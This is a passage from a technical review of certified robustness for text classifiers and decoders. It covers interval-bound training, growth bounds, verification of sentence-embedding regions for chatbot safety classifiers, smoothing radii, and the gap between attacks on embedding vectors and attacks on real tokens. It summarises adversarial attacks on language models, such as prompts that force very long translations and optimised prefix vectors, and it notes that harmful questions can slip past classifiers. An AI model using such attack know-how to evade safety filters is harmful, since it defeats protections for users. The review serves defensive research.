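Starting from a smaller region also tightens the bounds. For a network of affine layers and ReLUs, interval bounds on the output are at most a constant times as wide as the widest input interval. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, therefore train the embeddings to narrow the input intervals. For each word, they sum the largest distance to any synonym in each coordinate. Training lowers this sum while pushing randomly chosen other words away, up to a set distance. Without this push, chains of synonyms would draw unrelated words together.

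They compared a convolutional network with and without the new embeddings, using the same synonym lists as Jia and colleagues. Both versions were trained with the interval bound in the loss.

| Certified accuracy | Bound in the loss | With new embeddings as well |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 76.7% | 84.8% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 88.7% | 93.7% |
| Film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 69.2% | 77.0% |

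The new embeddings also halved the number of training epochs. A genetic attack on 1,000 film reviews left 86.1% correctly labelled, only slightly above the certified figure, so the bounds were nearly tight. With these embeddings, even a classifier trained for one epoch without a bound in its loss reached 72.4% certified accuracy on film reviews, though further ordinary training lowered that accuracy. The choice of distance also mattered, as penalising only the widest coordinate instead of the total gave 60.6%.

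Wang and colleagues say that their approach with interval training does not extend to BERT because the attention bounds are too loose. Decoders have a more basic limit, since synonyms can share a small region only because the classifier should treat them alike. If a decoder's list for one position contains both "good" and "dull", moving their embeddings together would remove the difference a sentiment classifier needs.

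### Limiting the rate of change

To limit how quickly a network's output can change, Bouri and Saoud define a growth bound matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input j, in absolute value, everywhere in the region. If the inputs change by δ, output i then changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Adding the entries of M to the training loss reduced their total from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network and from 96.5 to 45.3 for a bidirectional LSTM. An epoch with this loss took 25 seconds for the LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

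The sum still assumes that every coordinate moves in its worst direction. A review of 200 words with 300 coordinates each has 60,000 inputs, so with entries of 0.001 and changes of 0.1 in each coordinate, the bound on the output is 6. A certificate also has to cover the whole network. The LSTM formula covers one step, from the previous state and the current word to the next state, so certifying a text would require combining the bounds for all its words. In the experiments with BERT vectors, M describes the network that takes those vectors as input, so it does not limit how far a changed word moves them.

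The 2026 successor by Bouri and colleagues also limits second derivatives, with bounds Tᵢⱼₖ, and states that output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

For a given network, the new bound cannot be tighter than the earlier one, because it adds a non-negative term to the same sum, although the paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness. The added term would help if the original sum used the derivatives at the original text instead of their maximum over the region. For example, suppose a network has a single input, its derivative is 0.5 at the original text and at most 2 anywhere in the region, its second derivative is at most 1, and the input changes by 0.5. The earlier bound is then 1, the new bound as published is 1.125, and the version with the local derivative is 0.375.

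Smaller second derivatives may still make the trained network more robust, but the comparison with its predecessor is unreliable. In sorting questions by topic, the new convolutional network scored 90.7% under one attack, against 67.3% for its predecessor. But the new network labelled only 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, and its score under attack counts only those texts. It therefore labelled about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. If the 67.3% counts all texts, the predecessor may well be more robust.

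### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Researchers have evaluated certified training most thoroughly on images. Kaulen and colleagues point out that these comparisons usually involve methods tuned to different compromises between accuracy and provable robustness. They instead searched 300 settings per method and benchmark for those where neither measure could improve without lowering the other. The table compares plain interval training with MTL-IBP, a newer method that combines the interval loss with the loss on adversarial examples. The radius is a fraction of the range of pixel values, and the figures come from one good setting for each method.

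| Images and box radius | Interval training: clean | certified | MTL-IBP: clean | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0% | 35.4% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.1% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 30.7% |

At the small radii, the newer method is clearly better on both measures. At 8/255, all the methods perform similarly, and the oldest is still among the best for some trade-offs between the two measures. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled at larger radii. Their figures somewhat overstate performance because they tuned on the test images, as is common. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were worse.

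The percentages were measured on images, so they do not transfer to text. The stall at larger radii could still occur with decoders, because a region that covers many unrelated tokens is large.

### Reachable tokens in a decoder

If every logit is uncertain by ±b, the test for reachable tokens keeps every token whose logit is within 2b of the highest. For example, suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The top logit is then about 8.2. Suppose also that the uncertainty is ±0.1 at the first position and triples at each step as tokens are fed back into the decoder.

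| Position | Uncertainty of each logit | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | ±0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | ±0.9 | 34 |
| 4 | ±2.7 | about 4,000 |
| 5 | ±8.1 | almost all 50,000 |

By the fifth position, the hull is practically that of the whole vocabulary. It no longer depends on the latent region or the earlier words, and the verification problem is the same as with a box that covers the whole alphabet. In a parallel decoder, the uncertainty doesn't grow from step to step, but a larger latent region has the same effect at each position. If the uncertainty is proportional to the region's radius, the table also describes one position as the radius grows by a factor of 81.

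With feedback, the growth can also be sudden. Once two tokens are possible at the first position, the region for the next input must contain both embeddings, however small the latent region is. The verifier could follow each token separately and keep the next input exact, but two possible tokens at each of 20 positions give about a million branches.

The case for training on the bound is strong when the lists are short and the words interchangeable. On film reviews, the networks that Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained this way had a certified accuracy within two points of their accuracy under attack, so little looseness remained. But those classifiers were shallow, and their lists had at most eight substitutes per word. The results are not evidence that training would work equally well for deep transformers or for lists with hundreds of unrelated tokens. Training can also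 close the gap between the two accuracies by making the model useless, as the almost constant classifier on SST-2 shows.

An experiment on parallel decoders could show whether training fixes the loose bounds. One would train the decoder and classifier on the bound at several depths and latent radii, tune them on separate validation data, and measure accuracy on unaltered texts, accuracy under a strong attack through the real decoder, and certified accuracy. One would also count the tokens that the bounds allow at each position and the distinct tokens that a thorough search makes the decoder emit. If certified accuracy stays close to accuracy under attack as depth and radius increase, and accuracy on unaltered texts holds up, training solves the problem. If certified accuracy falls further below accuracy under attack, and the bounds allow many more tokens than the search finds, that would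 suggest the bounds are still loose. If those two accuracies stay close but accuracy on unaltered texts collapses, tighter bounds will not help, and the latent region has to be smaller.

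## How much of the certified region corresponds to text

Even with perfectly tight bounds, a certificate's usefulness depends on which texts its region contains. As with word substitution, vectors in the region that match no text can make a proof fail, but they can't make a certificate false. If the region leaves out sentences that matter, the certificate is still true but covers less than a reader would assume.

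A useful measure of either problem has to count texts, because text makes up exactly 0% of the volume of every box, whether the box contains one text or all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. Each one is a single point in embedding space, and any finite number of points has zero volume.

### The embedding gap

*NLP Verification* uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region and the sentences it should represent. In its classifiers, a pretrained language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into one vector, and a small two-layer network assigns a label from 30 numbers derived from that vector. The verifier analyses only the small network, which makes the proofs much easier, but nobody can list the sentences that Sentence-BERT maps into a given box. A program can check every entry in a table of word vectors, but with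 a sentence encoder it can only embed sentences one at a time and check whether each vector is in the box.

One data set has 6,800 questions, half of which should prompt a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. The other has 2,917 questions, about half of them medical, which a chatbot may have to refuse. The researchers built regions around the positive questions, meaning those about being a robot or about medicine, and measured two things. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier proves that every point gets the right label. Generalisability is

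G = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|,

where S₁ to S_l are the regions and V is a set of embedded new sentences that ought to have the same label. A program generated the new sentences by adding typos and by deleting, repeating or reordering words. For the medical questions it also used Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences.

The table gives results for classifiers trained in the standard way, which labelled about 94% of test questions correctly. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

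| Region | Robot: ERAN | Marabou | New sentences inside | Medical: ERAN | Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.005 | 88.7% | – | 2.0% | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |
| Cube around each sentence, half-width 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
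| One box around all positive sentences | 0.0% | – | 50.9% | 0.0% | – | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes have the highest proof rate, but only 10 of 11,209 new medical sentences fell inside them. For the robot questions, boxes around altered versions contained more new sentences than cubes of half-width 0.05 and allowed more proofs. For the medical questions, the boxes also allowed more proofs. They contained practically the same share of new sentences as the cubes, even though their average volume was 200 times as large.

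The results also confirm that a region's volume is a poor guide to how much text it contains. The 3,400 boxes for the robot questions filled about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the box around all the training sentences, yet contained almost half of the new ones. The single large box had more than 10¹⁶ times their combined volume but contained only three percentage points more.

It helped to search each box for the worst point and train the network to label that point correctly. After this training, Marabou verified 45.1% of the robot boxes and 82.2% of the medical ones. Simply adding Polyjuice's sentences to the training data lowered the medical figure from 61.6% to 38.2%.

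The generalisability figure of 47.7% for new robot questions counts sentences in every box, including boxes that the verifier failed to prove, so it is not the share that certificates cover. If the sentences were spread evenly, about 0.451 × 47.7%, or 22%, would lie in a proved box. The real share is probably lower, because smaller boxes are easier to prove and contain fewer sentences. The new sentences were also produced by the same kinds of automatic alteration as the boxes, so questions from real users would probably fall inside the boxes less often.

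### Rotating the box

Part of the empty space in a box comes from its orientation. Suppose four sentences have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The smallest box around them with sides parallel to the axes measures 3 by 3, an area of 9. The points vary mostly along the diagonal, so a box turned by 45 degrees can enclose them with sides of 4.24 and 1.41, an area of 6. The same reduction in each of 15 pairs of coordinates would shrink a 30-dimensional box to 0.2% of its original volume.

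*NLP Verification* finds the directions with a singular value decomposition, which factors the matrix of embeddings as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions of greatest variation, and multiplying X by V lines them up with the axes. All the regions in the table use this rotation.

A zonotope, a shape made by adding line segments in several directions, can fit even more closely. The verifier CORA certified the Polyjuice-trained medical classifier on 29.1% of rotated boxes and 55.7% of zonotopes. Using a better verifier made a larger difference. On the same rotated boxes, Marabou certified 82.2% and α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, certified 88.4%. So on at least 59% of the boxes, the label was constant throughout and CORA failed because its bounds were loose, not because the boxes contained empty space.

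### Paraphrases outside the sample

A box around a list of permitted words contains every word on the list, but a box around sampled paraphrases is only guaranteed to contain the sample. A new paraphrase falls outside the box if any of its coordinates is below the sample's minimum or above its maximum for that coordinate.

Suppose the new paraphrase comes from the same source as the n sampled ones. In one coordinate, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values, so it lies between the sample's extremes with probability

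1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With seven sentences per box, a new sentence has a 0.75 probability of falling inside the box in any one coordinate. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the probability of falling inside in all of them would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%, and raising it to 90% would take about 570 sentences per box. The measured shares are far higher than 0.02% because real coordinates are correlated, many typos barely move the vector, and a sentence counts if it lands in any of the 3,400 boxes. But the calculation shows why a few samples are a poor basis for claims about all paraphrases, even those from the same generator. A different generator, or a person, may use constructions that the first one never produces.

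### Sentences inside the region with another label

A certified region can also contain new sentences that belong to another class, which *NLP Verification* calls embedding errors. In its example, the chatbot Vicuna was asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the listener is human. If the region contains this sentence, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

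The rewriting may change the meaning, as it did here, or the encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together. The researchers left negation out of the medical alterations because "no pain when straightening knee" is a different complaint from "pain when straightening knee". To keep known negative sentences out of the single large box, they moved one side of the box inward just past each one, choosing the side that excluded the fewest positive sentences. New negative sentences may still fall inside, as may slightly altered versions of the excluded ones.

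The harm from an embedding error depends on the label the region certifies. An unrelated question inside a region certified as medical only gets an unnecessary refusal, but a dangerous question inside a region certified as safe to answer always passes the classifier.

Training over larger regions can make the classifier raise more false alarms. On altered test questions about being a robot, this training raised recall, the share of positive questions that the classifier found, from 72% to 95%, but lowered precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, from 95% to 81%. With a larger encoder, whose boxes had more than 10⁵⁰ times the volume, recall reached 99% but precision fell to 58%, compared with about 50% for labelling every question positive.

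### Balls that contain one text

A certified ball around a text's embeddings may contain no other text. Replacing one token moves the text's vector by the distance between the two tokens' embeddings. If the radius is smaller than the distance from each of the text's tokens to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, every other text of the same length lies outside the ball. The certificate then proves no more about text than running the classifier once on the original would.

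Replacing k tokens with others at distances d₁ to d_k moves the vector by √(d₁² + … + d_k²). If nearest neighbours are 1 apart, a ball that includes ten nearest-neighbour replacements needs a radius of √10, or about 3.2. But the same ball includes a single replacement at that distance, possibly by an unrelated word.

Measured distances suggest that small balls rarely contain a useful substitute. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the embeddings of a language model's tokens and found only a small fraction close enough for a swap to have a negligible effect. The close pairs were often the same word with and without a leading space, or special symbols. They also derived an approximate bound on the model's score after token swaps,

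Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where D is the combined distance of the swaps, p is the score when noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the model's parameters, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. For σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which they established for one model's average score on a safety test, the bound stays above one half only if D is below 0.0038.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the entries in a Llama model's embedding table. With 4,096 entries per token, the embeddings of two unrelated tokens would typically be about 1.8 apart (0.02 × √8,192), nearly 500 times the limit. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different models, but even if it were off by a factor of two or three, the distance would still far exceed the limit. Chen and colleagues describe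 this part of their work as a heuristic analysis and exclude changes that alter how the text splits into tokens.

#### Translating a radius into words

A radius is informative when we can say which word changes it allows. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifiers by voting over randomly altered inputs, with different noise for synonym swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions. Three of the resulting radii are easy to interpret. For example, a deletion radius of 2 allows up to two deleted words, and a reordering radius of 100 allows words to move up to 100 places in total.

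For synonym swaps, the radius limits the sum of the replacements' ranks, where a word's nearest synonym has rank 1. In a 50-word text, a radius of 200 allows replacing every word with any of its four nearest synonyms. It also allows replacing four words with their 50th-nearest synonyms, which may be much worse substitutes.

Certification against insertions adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, so the radius is a distance in embedding space. To interpret it, Zhang, Hong and colleagues measured how far 65,713 words lie from their nearest neighbours. In the GloVe embeddings that their LSTM used, a radius of 0.2 covered only about 7% of cases for each word's three nearest neighbours. In BERT's embeddings, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of cases for the five nearest neighbours and 11% for the fifty nearest.

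These percentages describe replacing a word with a neighbour better than they describe inserting a word. Text-CRS keeps every input at a fixed length, so an inserted word pushes out the last entry, and the certificate depends on the distance between the vectors of the inserted word and the lost entry. In a short text, the last entry is padding, whose vector is all zeros. The inserted word's vector must then lie within the certified radius of the origin, and its distance from similar words doesn't matter.

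Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes the classifier harder to train. With two labels and σ = 1.5, a radius of 2 requires the winning label to get at least Φ(2/1.5), or 91%, of the votes. BERT trained directly with this noise had 50% accuracy on film reviews, no better than chance. Starting from a model trained with weaker noise raised accuracy to 84%. The paper's main results also include certified accuracies without a minimum radius, such as 82.2% for film reviews under insertion with the LSTM, and these don't show how many insertions the certificates allow.

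### Weighting the region by real data

If empty space causes failures, one response is to stop counting it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare a text only with other texts from the data distribution. For a text x with correct label y, they define its volatility as the average of

|loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d(h(x), h(x′))

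over labelled texts (x′, y′) drawn from the data. Here h gives the network's internal vector after a chosen layer, and d is the distance between two such vectors. A network is knowledge continuous if the average volatility stays below a chosen limit. Vectors that belong to no text never enter the average.

Some inputs have no correct label, such as a random string of letters and digits given to a sentiment classifier, so requiring stable behaviour there is pointless. The right measure of distance also depends on the task. "I am happy" and "I am sad" have the same sentence structure but opposite sentiment, and the network's internal vectors can reflect whichever difference matters to the task.

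Volatility is an average, so it can hide a nearby text with a much higher loss. Suppose a text has a loss of 0.1. Of the other texts, 99% lie at a distance of 2 and have a loss of 0.2, while 1% lie at a distance of 0.1 and have a loss of 3. The change in loss divided by distance is 0.05 for the first group and 29 for the second, so the volatility is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 29, or about 0.34. A worst-case limit on the rate of change would have to be at least 29.

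The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. A volatility of 0.34 implies that at most 3.4% of texts drawn from the data have a ratio of 10 or more, though there may be some. This is reasonable protection against ordinary variation in wording, but an attacker doesn't draw texts at random and can search for the rare neighbour or write something unlike anything in the data.

### Attacks on vectors and attacks on words

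Attacks on continuous vectors often succeed where attacks on real words fail. Wang, Huang and colleagues, who proved limits on the length of image captions, also tried to make a German–English translation model produce very long outputs. They started with 100 sentences whose translations had at most 75 tokens.

Randomly replacing input tokens with other real tokens rarely worked. Out of a million altered inputs, between 3 and 79 produced outputs of more than 100 tokens, depending on how many tokens the attack could replace. A gradient attack did better by optimising a Gumbel-softmax version of the input and then sampling real tokens from the result. When it could replace every token, about 10% of its attacks produced outputs of more than 100 tokens. When the attack could use any vectors instead of real tokens, it always produced outputs of more than 500 tokens.

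The gap between 10% and 100% overstates the difference between certifying vectors and certifying text. The vectors could move anywhere, while a certified region confines them. The token attack may also have missed inputs that work, so more than 10% of the sentences may have been vulnerable. Still, the model clearly failed at some vectors that the token attack could not reproduce with words.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues optimised a single vector that changed a language model's behaviour when placed before the prompt, then replaced it with the nearest token embedding. The effect disappeared, and the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation. They also optimised two such vectors separately and tested points on the line between them. The loss was low near both ends, but high everywhere once they rounded the points to tokens.

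Making the vector more tolerant of noise did not stop rounding to tokens from destroying its effect. Optimisation still succeeded with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each coordinate, ten times the spread of the embedding table. In 4,096 dimensions such noise typically has length 12.8, much more than the estimated distance of 1.8 between two tokens. The optimised vector may have ended up far from every token, or moving it towards the nearest token may have been unusually harmful. Rounding every 300 steps during optimisation also failed, as did using other measures of distance.

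### From a failed proof to a mislabelled text

When a complete verifier rejects a region, it supplies a point where the label changes. A quick test is to round that point to permitted words and run the classifier on the result. If the label changes, the classifier is vulnerable to a real text. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because another combination of permitted words may still change the label.

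For word substitution, including points that correspond to no text in the certified region can lower certified accuracy very little. In the best convolutional network of Jia and colleagues, these points and loose bounds together lower it by at most 0.8 percentage points. There is no comparable measurement for regions that contain hundreds of unrelated tokens, or for regions around a decoder's outputs.

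For short texts, one could determine why certification fails. If a region contains at most a million texts, one can run the classifier on all of them and a complete verifier on the region. If some text changes the label, the classifier is not robust on real text. If no text changes the label but the verifier finds a point that does, certification fails only because the region includes points that correspond to no text. If the verifier certifies the region but a faster method could not, the faster method's bounds are too loose. The share of failures of each kind would show whether to retrain the classifier, choose a tighter region or use a better verifier.

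Finding sentences that the certified regions miss requires a different test, using paraphrases written by people and by generators that were not used to build the regions. People would label each paraphrase, and the researchers would then report the share that falls inside a region whose label matches the human one, the share inside a region whose label doesn't match, and the share outside every region.

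Running the classifier on the same paraphrases would measure its average accuracy without any region, so a high first share is not enough. A certificate adds protection against an attacker who searches for a sentence the classifier mislabels. The test should therefore include such a search, with attackers free to use any paraphrase that people accept as equivalent. If they easily find mislabelled paraphrases, and nearly all of these lie outside the proved regions, the regions are too small to protect the classifier, however many the verifier has proved.
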